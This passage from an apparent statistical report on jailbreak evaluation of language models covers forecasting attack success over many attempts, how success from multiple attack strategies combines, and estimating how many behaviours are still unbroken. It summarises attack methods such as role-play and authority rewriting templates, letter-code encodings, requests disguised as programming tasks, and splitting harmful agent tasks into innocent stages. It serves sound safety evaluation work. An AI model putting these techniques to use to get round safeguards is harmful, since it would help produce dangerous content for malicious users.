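These limits use only ASR@R. The full counts of successes contain more information and can narrow the range considerably. Singh and Singh tested this with public records of 10,000 attempts by language models at each of several hundred maths and programming problems. They calculated which failure rates at 1,000 attempts were compatible with the counts from fewer attempts per problem, assuming an unlimited supply of problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the highest compatible failure rate was between 1.5 and 2,600 times the lowest across four combinations of model and problem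 set. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrank to about 3% of the failure rate for both models on a set of competition maths problems.

Those widths can't be assumed to hold for jailbreaks, where the mixing distributions may look quite different, but the uncertainty has the same source. Behaviours with $p$ well below $1/R$ mostly show no success in $R$ attempts, and those with $p$ above $1/N$ mostly break within $N$. A forecast from $N = 100$ attempts to $R = 1{,}000$ therefore depends heavily on behaviours with $p$ between 0.001 and 0.01. Singh and Singh treat a large group of such behaviours as a warning sign, but show that its size alone doesn't determine how wide the range is.

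### Behaviours that never break

If a share $\pi$ of behaviours have $p$ exactly zero, the curve levels off below 100%, with ASR@N approaching $1-\pi$ as $N$ grows. Feng and colleagues suggest that $p$ could be zero where a filter blocks the request every time or the system restricts the form of the output. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts per behaviour against open models guarded by a published defence, and 78% of the behaviours on Qwen2.5-7B and 85% on Gemma-2-9B were still unbroken.

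Recorded attempts cannot show that $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero, only that it is small. The difference has little effect on short forecasts but a large effect on long ones. In records analysed by Singh and Singh, a model failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 programming problems. If $p$ is zero for those 87, an average of 71.3% of the set remains unsolved after 1,000 attempts. They also tried a standard correction that gives each of the 87 a $p$ of about 0.00005, which lowered the figure to 67.8%. After a million attempts, 62% of the problems remain unsolved under the first assumption and practically none under the second.

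The number of unbroken behaviours also depends on the judge. Biroli attacked 400 requests from AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests, with 10,000 random variations each. On the model Qwen2.5-3B, a judge called Granite Guardian found at least one harmful answer to every request. HarmBench's classifier found none for 5 of the requests, and 39 requests had no answer that both judges called harmful. The same answers can therefore suggest a plateau at about 90% if both judges must agree, or no plateau if Granite Guardian is the only judge.

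### How hard behaviours produce a power law

On a single behaviour, the chance of surviving falls exponentially with the number of attempts, because each attempt multiplies it by $1-p$. The average over many behaviours can fall much more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that on most of their models, $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$ roughly followed a power law, proportional to $N^{-b}$ for some constant $b$. When few behaviours remain unbroken, the unbroken share $S(N)$ is close to $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$, so it follows the same law.

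Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this to the hardest behaviours. Suppose that near zero, the density of $p$ is approximately $C p^{b-1}$ for some constants $C$ and $b$. At large $N$, only behaviours with tiny $p$ survive, and for them $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$. Then

$$S(N) \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-Np}\, C p^{b-1}\, dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\, N^{-b},$$

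where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Substituting $u = Np$ moves all the dependence on $N$ outside the integral. Easy behaviours drop out early, and the survivors at any given $N$ are mostly those with $p$ around $1/N$ or below. The exponent $b$ measures how quickly the supply of such behaviours thins out towards zero. With $b = 1$, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share to a tenth. With $b = 0.3$, they only halve it.

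Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, if the curve follows a power law for all large $N$, the density must have this form near zero. But a measured curve covers only a finite range of $N$, and many densities can produce similar curves over that range.

The exception in the data of Hughes and colleagues was Llama 3 8B, whose share of unbroken requests fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attack broke all 159 requests on this model within the allowed attempts, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the fall.

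The direct evidence on the density is rougher for jailbreaks than for maths problems. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request once an attempt succeeded, so if Schaeffer and colleagues worked from those records, each estimate of $p$ rests on about one success. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that fitting a distribution to $p$ recovers the exponent with roughly a tenth of the error of fitting a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes. But they tested this on simulated data from a distribution with a power-law tail, so the result doesn't show that the distribution for real attacks has one.

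### The Beta model and its forecast

Feng and colleagues make a more specific assumption. Their method, SABER, takes $p$ to follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with density

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

The constant $B(\alpha,\beta) = \Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta)/\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)$ makes the total probability equal to 1. Near zero the density behaves like $p^{\alpha-1}$, so $\alpha$ plays the part of $b$ above. Multiplying the density by $(1-p)^N$ merely changes $\beta$ to $\beta+N$ in the numerator, which gives the unbroken share exactly:

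$$S(N) = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

SABER sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the values that make the recorded success counts most probable. Unlike the plug-in estimate, this fit allows for a range of small values of $p$ when a behaviour shows no success.

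The most accurate version of SABER then uses the measured ASR@R as an anchor. Dividing the approximation at $N$ by the approximation at $R$ cancels the constant in front, leaving

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1-(1-\text{ASR@}R)\left(\frac{R}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

The forecast always lies above ASR@R, and $\hat\alpha$ determines how far. One can also turn the formula round to find how many attempts an attacker needs for a target success rate $\tau$:

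$$\hat N_\tau = R\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR@}R}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\hat\alpha}$$

For an attack that breaks 70% of behaviours in 100 attempts, the two formulas give these results.

| $\hat\alpha$ | Forecast ASR@1,000 | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% | about 6 billion |
| 0.3 | 85% | about 39,000 |
| 1 | 97% | 600 |

A small $\alpha$ thus means slow growth. Both formulas imply this, and so does the derivation, since a small $\alpha$ puts many behaviours very close to zero. Feng and colleagues mistakenly say of the second formula that when $\alpha$ is small, risk grows rapidly and a high success rate may need surprisingly few attempts.

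The slip doesn't affect the forecasts, which did well in tests. When Feng and colleagues predicted ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts on each of 159 behaviours, the anchored forecast missed by 1.66 percentage points on average over twelve combinations of attack, target and judge, where the plug-in estimate had missed by 12.04. (The paper's introduction prints 1.25, but the individual results average 1.66.)

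In six of the twelve combinations, the true ASR@1,000 was above 97%, so no forecast could be more than 3 points too high. On the other six, the mean error was 2.5 points for SABER and 17.3 for the plug-in estimate. SABER's largest error was on random text alterations against GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Its forecast was too low in nine of the twelve combinations, so a cautious evaluator would expect the true success rate to be a little above it.

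The method also worked fairly well when fitted to fewer behaviours. Its mean error was 1.7 points with all 159, 2.1 with 80, and 2.9 with 40.

A Beta distribution can still be the wrong shape. Schaeffer and colleagues found that on most models, no request had a $p$ above some low ceiling, such as 0.01 or 0.1, and they had to add a parameter for that ceiling to get a good fit.

Singh and Singh found a similar failure on a set of 127 school maths problems. The model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. The fitted Beta could not represent one isolated hard problem, and its forecast of the failure rate at 1,000 attempts was at least 85 times too low. The true failure rate was only about 0.2%, so the forecast success rate was off by about 0.2 percentage points. That error is trivial when estimating the average, but it would matter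 to someone asking whether any problem in the set remains hard.

Evaluators can improve a long forecast by using more of their attempts on hard behaviours. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same Beta model for problem-solving and works out how best to divide a fixed number of attempts among problems to estimate success at $N$. A problem's best share is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2N-1}}$, which is largest at $p = 1/(2N)$. For $N = 1{,}000$, most attempts should go to problems with $p$ near 0.0005, and a problem with $p = 0.1$ needs hardly any. Since nobody knows $p$ in advance, the method adjusts the division as results come in. It beat equal division by a wide margin on some simulated data, but the paper could not isolate its benefit on real data. Singh and Singh add that uneven sampling cannot by itself settle the success rate at large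 $N$, so the forecast still needs a model.

### An exponent that drifts

Biroli argues that the curve is not a power law at all. His model, borrowed from the physics of glasses, treats a harmful answer as an escape from a trap. Each request has a barrier that the attack must get over, and each variation of the wording adds a barrier of its own. When the attacker draws one answer per variation, ASR@N depends only on the request's effective barrier, $B = -\log p$. Biroli takes $B$ to follow a normal distribution across requests, which means that $p$ follows a log-normal one. Then

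$$S(N) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(-N e^{-B}\right)\right], \qquad B \sim \text{Normal}(m, s^2).$$

A request tends to survive $N$ attempts if its barrier is higher than $\log N$. If barriers are normally distributed, high ones become rare increasingly fast, so the unbroken share falls more steeply on logarithmic axes as $N$ grows. This steepness is the local exponent. It is constant for a power law, but in Biroli's model it rises, eventually growing roughly as $\log N / s^2$.

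On Qwen2.5-3B, the local exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. This seems to rule out a fixed exponent but not the Beta model, whose exact formula gives a local exponent of about $\alpha N/(N+\beta)$, which also rises and levels off only once $N$ is well above $\beta$. Biroli reports that the two models were equally accurate on Qwen2.5-3B up to about 300 attempts.

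The larger Qwen2.5-7B gives a cleaner comparison, because no single request made up more than half of the unbroken share until after 5,000 attempts.

| Local exponent on Qwen2.5-7B | N = 30 | N = 100 | N = 300 | N = 1,000 | N = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, Granite judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Measured, HarmBench judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Log-normal model, HarmBench judge | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

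The exponent kept rising over a hundredfold range of attempts with no sign of levelling off. Suppose an attack with the HarmBench exponents has left 30% of behaviours unbroken after 100 attempts. If the exponent is held at 0.24, the predicted success rates are 83% at 1,000 attempts and 87% at 3,000. With the measured exponents, they are about 87% and 93%. A rising exponent would also explain why most of SABER's forecasts were slightly too low, although Feng and colleagues used different attacks and mostly different models.

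Biroli then fitted each model to 100 variations of every request and predicted the results up to 10,000 variations. Across the two Qwen models and three ways of judging, the log-normal model's predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23. The Beta model was less accurate in all six comparisons, with predictions off by a factor of 1.25 to 1.94.

The test was easier than it sounds, because Biroli drew 300 answers to each of the 100 variations. The fit therefore used 30,000 answers per request, which gives a far more precise estimate of each request's $p$ than 100 single attempts would. These long runs also used an unusual attack that added random noise to the numbers representing the text inside the language model, which an outsider cannot do to a commercial system. A smaller run that altered the text itself supported the general form of the statistical model,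 but it covered only 100 variations.

Like the Beta, the log-normal model has no behaviours with $p$ exactly zero, so both curves eventually reach 100%, and an evaluator must add a plateau by hand.

### Does growth become exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose that a strong enough attack changes the form of the curve. They studied adversarial text that an attacker adds to a request, and counted how often at least one of many sampled answers was unsafe. (They call this "prompt injection", although here the attacker is the user.) Without the added text, success grew slowly, as a power law. With it, they found that the unbroken share on weaker models fell roughly as

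$$S(N) \approx c\, N^{-\nu} e^{-\mu N}.$$

The two forms differ in the lower limit of the mixing distribution. If some requests have $p$ arbitrarily close to zero, $\mu$ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the hardest request has a positive probability $p_{\min}$ of being broken on each attempt, $\mu = -\log(1-p_{\min})$. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, the exponential factor alone cuts the unbroken share by more than 99% within 500 attempts.

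Halder and colleagues saw the exponential form clearly on Llama-3.2-3B, while the curve for a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law. In their theoretical model of text generation, short adversarial text produces the power law and long adversarial text produces the exponential.

Biroli offers a simpler explanation, which is that the test set is finite. With $P$ requests, $S(N)$ is an average of $P$ exponentials. Once $N$ exceeds $1/p$ for the hardest request, that request accounts for nearly all of what remains, and

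$$S(N) \approx \frac{(1-p_{\min})^N}{P}.$$

For any finite set of requests that can all be broken, the curve must therefore eventually decline exponentially, whatever the attack. This is because the hardest request in a list of 400 has a fixed $p$ above zero, even if the population it came from includes requests with $p$ arbitrarily close to zero.

Biroli's data fit this account. On Qwen2.5-3B with the Granite judge, the measured curve followed the log-normal model up to about 111 attempts, where the hardest request should start to dominate. The local exponent then rose sharply from about 2 to about 100. When Biroli drew random subsets of the requests, the curves for larger subsets became exponential later, as they should if the size of the set is the cause.

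Biroli checked a sample of answers by hand. Of 97 that only the Granite judge had flagged on the 20 hardest requests, just 2 were harmful. The minimum $p$ for those requests was therefore mostly Granite's false-alarm rate, so the break at 111 attempts reflects the judge's errors as well as the length of the list. With the stricter HarmBench judge, Biroli's model puts the break at around 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the run.

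Biroli also did not repeat the attacks that Halder and colleagues used. His model covers independent random variations and excludes attacks that refine a prompt step by step. Optimised text could well raise the minimum $p$ across a whole population of requests, which random noise may not do. The contrast between weak and strong models doesn't settle the matter either, because a weaker model would have a higher $p$ on its hardest request, so the curve for a finite list of requests would turn exponential sooner under either explanation. For the same reason, the fast decline that Schaeffer and colleagues discussed on Llama 3 8B doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

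Halder and colleagues published their summary in June 2026, before Biroli's paper, and do not appear to have answered it since. Repeating their experiment with lists of different lengths would help decide between the explanations. If the exponential decline starts at a larger $N$ as the list grows, the list is responsible. If it starts at the same $N$ and with the same $\mu$ on much longer lists, the attack probably does set a minimum. The cause makes no difference to a claim about one list of requests, because the decline on that list is real, but it matters when someone uses the curve to forecast success on requests outside the list.

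### How far each law has been tested

| Law | Growth at large N | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Power law (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Constant exponent | Curves up to about 10,000 attempts on 159 requests and seven models; forecasts tested on simulated data |
| Beta (Feng and colleagues) | Exponent levels off at $\alpha$ | Forecasts from 100 to 1,000 attempts on 159 requests, with two models, three attacks and two judges |
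| Log-normal (Biroli) | Exponent keeps rising | Forecasts from 100 to 10,000 variations on 400 requests and two small Qwen models, with one kind of noise |
| Power law turning exponential (Halder and colleagues) | Exponential in the end | Fits to measured curves with two kinds of adversarial text |

The last law has evidence from the widest range of language models. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* covers models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and requests from both AdvBench and HarmBench. But predicting an unmeasured part of a curve is a harder test than describing a curve already measured, and the Beta and log-normal models have passed that harder test on real attacks.

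The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Feng and colleagues measured errors in percentage points of attack success, while Biroli measured ratios of the unbroken share. In its largest miss, SABER forecast that 17.5% of behaviours would remain unbroken when 11.4% did, a ratio of 1.5, which is within the range of errors Biroli found for the Beta model. For a tenfold extension with the same attack, model, judge and kind of request, the Beta model has usually come within a few percentage points. For a hundredfold extension, the log-normal model has been more accurate, but only in tests on two small open models, with far more data per request than most evaluators collect.

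Beyond 10,000 attempts, the forecast depends largely on which law is chosen. Suppose 30% of behaviours remain unbroken at that point and the local exponent is 0.3. If the exponent stays at 0.3, the success rate at a million attempts will be about 92%. If it climbs steadily to 0.9, the rate will be about 98%, and if the unbroken share starts to fall exponentially soon after 10,000 attempts, the rate will be practically 100%. If the remaining behaviours cannot be broken, the curve will stay flat at 70%.

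## How the total grows as strategies are added

A new strategy adds to union coverage only the behaviours that no earlier strategy broke. A strategy that breaks half the test set adds nothing if earlier strategies had already broken that half.

### Limits on the union

Let $A_j$ be the attack success rate of strategy $j$, and let $U$ be the union coverage of $m$ strategies. Then

$$\max_j A_j \;\le\; U \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\ \sum_j A_j\Big).$$

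The union is at its lower limit when the best strategy breaks every behaviour the others break. It equals the sum when no two strategies break the same behaviour, as in Goodfellow's example of attacks that each fool a classifier on a different picture.

Statistical independence gives a value between these limits. Two strategies are independent across a test set if learning that one of them broke a behaviour doesn't change the odds that the other did. The shares of surviving behaviours then multiply:

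$$U_{\text{ind}} = 1-\prod_j (1-A_j).$$

Independent strategies still overlap. If two of them break 50% of behaviours each, they both break about 25% by coincidence, and the union is 75%. With two strategies, the true union differs from this value by exactly the covariance of their results:

$$U = 1-(1-A_1)(1-A_2)-\text{Cov}.$$

The covariance is positive when strategies tend to break the same behaviours, which is common because some requests succeed with almost any strategy. It is negative when strategies specialise, for example if one works mainly on hacking requests and the other mainly on requests for propaganda, and the union is then larger than it would be if the strategies were independent.

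### Three templates and 36 settings

Papers often report a success rate for each strategy but not how the successes overlap. Maple and colleagues reported both the rates and the overlap for two attacks on small open models, using 100 HarmBench behaviours and HarmBench's classifier as the judge.

The rewriting search ran for up to three rounds of revision. Its three templates told the attacker model to rely on role play, logical argument or appeals to authority. After one round on Mistral-7B, the authority template had broken 24% of behaviours, role play 19% and logic 17%. The share broken by at least one template must therefore lie between 24% and 60%. It would be 48.9% if the templates succeeded independently, and the measured share was 48%.

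The other attack, bijection learning, teaches the target an invented letter code inside the prompt and then sends the request in that code. Maple and colleagues varied how many letters the code leaves unchanged and how many practice examples the prompt contains. They used six levels of each, which gave 36 settings.

| Portfolio | Best strategy | Sum, capped at 100% | Independence value | Measured union |
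|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 templates, Mistral-7B, 1 round | 24% | 60% | 49% | 48% |
| Same, 2 rounds | 47% | 100% | 79% | 75% |
| Same, 3 rounds | 69% | 100% | 93% | 88% |
| 3 templates, Qwen3-0.6B, 1 round | 35% | 94% | 68% | 66% |
| Same, 3 rounds | 75% | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| 36 code settings, Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 36 code settings, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 100% | 96% | 85% |
| 36 code settings, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 97% | 64% | 43% |

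The union for the templates is always slightly below the value expected if they succeeded independently. After one round on Mistral the difference is negligible. After three rounds, 12 behaviours survived all three templates, compared with the 6 to 7 expected under independence. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. So some behaviours were hard for all three templates, though fewer than one might expect from three versions of a single attack.

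The code settings overlapped much more on Llama-3.1-8B, where only two of the six code levels ever succeeded. At one of them, the six settings, which differed only in the number of practice examples, had a combined coverage of 31%, far below the 49% that independence predicts. At the other level, the figures were 16% and 30%. But the two levels had only 4 broken behaviours in common, close to the 5 expected by chance. Changing the number of practice examples mostly broke the same behaviours again, while changing the code level broke different ones.

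The more successful of these two levels leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the prompt contains the request in plain text after some practice examples. That level also produced the 81% on Mistral. The attack therefore worked best without any encoding, at least on these weakly defended models.

Maple and colleagues also propose a measure of how far the best setting exceeds the average one, $(\text{best}-\text{mean})/\text{best}$. For the code settings on Mistral, it is 0.80, with a mean of 16% and a best of 81%. It depends heavily on which weak settings the evaluator includes. Fifteen of the 36 settings scored zero, and leaving them out would lower the measure to about 0.66, while the union would stay at 100%.

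### Repeating the best strategy as a control

Maple and colleagues ran each template once, so their union of 48% uses three runs per behaviour, while the best template's 24% uses one. Some of the gap may therefore come from luck in the extra runs rather than from the variety of templates.

The limits on ASR@N show how large the effect of luck could be. If the authority template breaks 24% of behaviours in one run, three independent runs break between 24% and 56% ($1-0.76^3$). At three rounds, the range is 69% to 97%. The measured unions of 48% and 88% fall inside these ranges, so repeating the best template could have broken fewer behaviours than mixing the templates, the same number, or more. The 48% union is close to the independence value, but this doesn't show which is true, since reruns of a single template would also match that value if every behaviour had the same $p$.

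An equal-budget comparison would separate the effects. The evaluator runs each of $m$ strategies once and compares the union with $m$ runs of the best strategy, on the same behaviours and with the same judge. Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that one run of strategy $j$ breaks behaviour $i$, and let $p_{i*}$ be that chance for the best strategy. The benefit of variety is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_i\left[(1-p_{i*})^m\right]-\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\prod_{j=1}^m(1-p_{ij})\Big].$$

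The first term is the share of behaviours that survive repeated runs of the best strategy, and the second is the share that survive the mixture. A positive $\Delta$ means that the mixture broke more behaviours than repetition did. With three templates, the evaluator could run each one three times, then compare three runs of the best template with one run of each. This takes nine runs per behaviour instead of three.

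The budgets must also match in how many answers each run draws from the target. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences, used two kinds of search. One tried a median of 720 candidates per behaviour and the other tried 24. Where the search with the smaller budget did worse, the paper treats that budget as the most obvious explanation. Unequal budgets can therefore support a conclusion only where the search with the smaller budget does better, because its budget can't explain that result.

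Repeated runs are useful as a control only if their results can differ. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks sent the same prompt every time to a model at temperature 0, so its hundred recorded attempts were practically one attempt. They raised the temperature to 1 and repeated the whole experiment. They now recommend checking what fraction of the answers for each behaviour are distinct, although a low fraction can also mean that a filter keeps returning the same refusal.

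The paper's main result shows how unequal budgets can make a combination look better than it is. The test used Llama-3.1-8B under SAGE, a defence that tells the model to assess a request before answering it. Disguising the request as a programming task broke 4.7% of behaviours per attempt, and 100 random respellings of the request broke 3%. Combining the disguise with a search of 100 attempts broke 67%, which the paper describes as nine times the sum of the parts. But the disguised prompt never changed, so 67% is the disguise's own success rate over 100 attempts. If both methods get 100 attempts, their union must be between 67% and 70%, nearly all of it from the disguise alone.

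Zhang and colleagues also ran a more informative test that gave every condition 100 attempts per behaviour. With random variation held constant, adding the disguise raised the number of behaviours broken under SAGE from 7 to 67. Against a separate classifier that screened requests, adding variation while keeping the encoding constant raised the number from 13 to 57. These gains therefore came from changing the method rather than from making more attempts.

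### Weak strategies and the pooled rate

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), shows how far weak strategies can lower the pooled success rate. The study covers three Anthropic models and 7,826 harmful requests, and counts a success only if at least four of five judge models agree.

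| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Iterative rewriting (part of the requests) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Six fixed disguises | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not run |
| All attempts pooled | 2.0% | 0.9% | 8.2% |
| Limits on union coverage | 8.5–16.8% | 5.0–7.9% | 8.8–16.4% |

On Opus 4.8, 1,315 of 66,954 attempts succeeded, a pooled rate of 2.0%. Fixed disguises, such as standard text encodings and role-play templates, made up 70% of all attempts and hardly ever worked. Tree search alone succeeded on 8.5% of the requests. An evaluator could push the pooled rate below 1% by adding enough useless disguises, without making the model any safer.

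Pooling also distorts the comparison between models. The pooled rate makes Fable 5.1 look four times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, mainly because nobody ran the fixed disguises against Fable 5.1. The two models' limits on union coverage are almost the same.

Franco reports how many requests each attack broke but not how many were broken by at least one attack, so the table's limits on that total are calculated from the per-attack counts. On Opus 4.8, tree search alone broke 667 distinct requests and all the attacks together had 1,315 successes, so the total lies between those two numbers. The published results for ten categories of harm raise the lower limit slightly. Iterative rewriting broke 134 cybersecurity requests and tree search broke 83, so iterative rewriting broke at least 51 that tree search did not. That brings the lower limit to 718 requests, or 9.2%.

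Sometimes the limits are enough to rank models without any information about overlap. Tree search and persuasion are the only two attacks that all three models faced in full. Their union is between 5.0% and 5.4% on Fable 5, between 8.5% and 11.5% on Opus 4.8, and between 8.8% and 16.4% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 therefore has the lowest coverage in this test whatever the overlap, but the order of the other two is uncertain. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less reliable because Franco used a newer attacker model against it.

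Fable 5's lead also comes partly from empty replies. It returned no text for 44% of the prompts in these two attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that received an answer, tree search succeeded about equally often on both models, at 9.7% on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. An empty reply is a real failure for the attacker, but one who found a way to get more replies from Fable 5 might do considerably better than 5.0%.

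Trying every strategy on every request takes one evaluation for each pairing of request and strategy. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) calls that many evaluations unrealistic for an average attacker. An attacker could run fewer by testing every strategy on a few requests and using the most successful one on the rest, but this at best achieves the best single strategy's success rate. The trial can also favour an inferior strategy, as the paper found with one ordering of the requests on Llama-3.1-70B.

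### Why coverage curves flatten

A coverage curve plots the union after one strategy, two strategies and so on. It tends to flatten because early strategies succeed on the easy behaviours, leaving fewer for later strategies to add.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) measured this on AI agents in *Helpful to a Fault*. One model wrote plans that split a harmful task into innocent-looking stages, and another carried out each plan in conversation with the agent. Each of 176 prompts was tested with up to ten plans, and testing stopped early if one succeeded completely. The score is the share of a task's checks that the agent met under the most successful plan, averaged over prompts.

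| Agent's model | Best of up to 5 plans | Best of up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

Doubling the number of plans added only 3 to 5 points for every model. But all the plans came from one plan-writing model, so we can infer little from this slow growth about how much a different kind of attack would add.

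Talokar and colleagues add up the share of prompts broken after one plan, after two, and so on up to ten, so that the total reflects how quickly prompts are broken as well as the final share. If two agents both end at 50%, but one gets there with the first plan and the other only with the tenth, the first agent's total is 5.0 and the second's is at least 0.5. The total helps compare attackers with small budgets, but it depends on the order of the plans.

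The order in which strategies are added can also change the shape of the curve. Maple and colleagues drew their coverage curves greedily, starting with the best strategy and then repeatedly adding whichever one broke the most new behaviours. This puts the least useful strategies at the end, so the curve usually finishes flat. The flat end partly reflects this sorting, though it may look as if the attack has run out of new behaviours to break.

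In the invented table from the beginning of the report, for example, strategy A breaks behaviours 1 and 2, B breaks 3 and 4, and C breaks only 4. In greedy order, coverage rises from 40% to 80%, and adding C leaves it at 80%. Averaged over all possible orders, coverage goes from 33% to 60% to 80%, so it is still rising when the last strategy is added.

Ecologists call such an average a rarefaction curve, and use it to compare how many species they would find in samples of different sizes. If $f_i$ is the number of strategies that break behaviour $i$, the average coverage of $k$ strategies chosen from $m$ is

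$$\hat U(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\frac{\binom{m-f_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}\right].$$

This is the combinatorial estimator of ASR@N with strategies in place of attempts. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) uses an exact formula of this kind to count the different items that appear when someone repeats a query. *CoFiBreak* (2026) counts the distinct strategies among an attack's successes, approximating the average with 80 random orderings. It finds 1.6 to 2.0 times as many for its own method as for a rival with the same number of successes.

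On the average curve, the last strategy adds $Q_1/m$ behaviours, where $Q_1$ is the number of behaviours that exactly one strategy broke. If $Q_1$ is large, the total was probably still growing when testing stopped.

### Forecasting from behaviours broken once or twice

The number of behaviours that fell to only one or two strategies also helps forecast how many more would fall if strategies were added. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many species their traps have missed. They rely on the species caught only rarely, because those were nearly missed too, while common species are little help in estimating the missing ones. *STADS* (2018) applied these methods to software testing, with test inputs in place of traps. In a jailbreak evaluation, the strategies are the traps and the broken behaviours are the species caught.

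Suppose a strategy drawn at random from some pool breaks behaviour $i$ with probability $q_i$. After $m$ strategies, let $Q_k$ be the number of behaviours that exactly $k$ of them broke, counting in $Q_0$ only behaviours with $q_i$ above zero. The expected values are

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_0]=\sum_i(1-q_i)^m,\quad \mathbb{E}[Q_1]=m\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{m-1},\quad \mathbb{E}[Q_2]=\tfrac{m(m-1)}{2}\sum_i q_i^2(1-q_i)^{m-2}.$$

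By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum is at most the product of the sums on either side of it. Rearranging, and putting the observed counts in place of the expected ones, gives the estimator known as Chao2, after the statistician Anne Chao:

$$\hat Q_0=\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}.$$

It estimates a lower limit on the number of behaviours that the pool could break but hasn't yet. The estimate is close to the true number if the rarely broken behaviours are about equally hard, and tends to be too low if some are much harder than others. To forecast the number of behaviours $S$ broken after $t$ more strategies, *STADS* gives the formula

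$$\hat S(m+t)=S(m)+\hat Q_0\left[1-\left(1-\frac{Q_1}{m\hat Q_0+Q_1}\right)^t\right].$$

Suppose ten strategies break 60 of 100 behaviours. Of these 60, 20 were broken by exactly one strategy and another 15 by exactly two. This gives $\hat Q_0 = 0.9\times 400/30 = 12$, so the pool could eventually break an estimated 72 behaviours. The fraction in the second formula is $20/140$, or one seventh, so ten more strategies should add $12\times[1-(6/7)^{10}]$, about 9 behaviours.

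Unlike an ecologist, the evaluator knows that the total cannot exceed 100. If every behaviour is breakable, $Q_0$ is 40, and the same formula gives a different forecast.

| Further strategies | Forecast with $Q_0 = 12$ | Forecast with $Q_0 = 40$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.7 | 61.9 |
| 5 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| 10 | 69.4 | 75.4 |
| Unlimited | 72 | 100 |

The two forecasts are nearly the same for the next strategy but differ by 28 behaviours in the long run. Small errors in the counts also affect the long-run estimate more than nearer forecasts. If two strategies had broken 10 behaviours instead of 15, with the other counts unchanged, the long-run estimate would rise from 72 to 78, but the forecast for ten more strategies would rise only from 69 to 72. This supports the usual advice in ecology to forecast no further than twice the current sample size. False alarms by the judge matter too, because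 a single one can make an unbroken behaviour look as if one strategy broke it.

Other estimators may do better when behaviours differ widely in difficulty. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) compared new estimators with several established ones, including one related to Chao's. The new estimators were more accurate on every distribution tested except the one in which all species were equally common.

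### When new strategies do not resemble the old ones

The forecast assumes that the next strategies come from the same pool as the tested ones and take about the same effort. *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity* treated whole studies as samples, and warns that some had involved more work than others. A portfolio that mixes a single template with a search of several hundred prompts has the same problem.

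Near-copies cause a less obvious error. If an evaluator enters every strategy twice with trivial changes, nearly every broken behaviour will be counted as broken by at least two strategies. $Q_1$ then drops towards zero, and so does Chao's estimate of what is left to find. The bijection tests used six different numbers of practice examples, and those six versions were probably near-copies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) allow for near-copies when they estimate the cost of breaking a model. They count ten variations on one technique as roughly one success.

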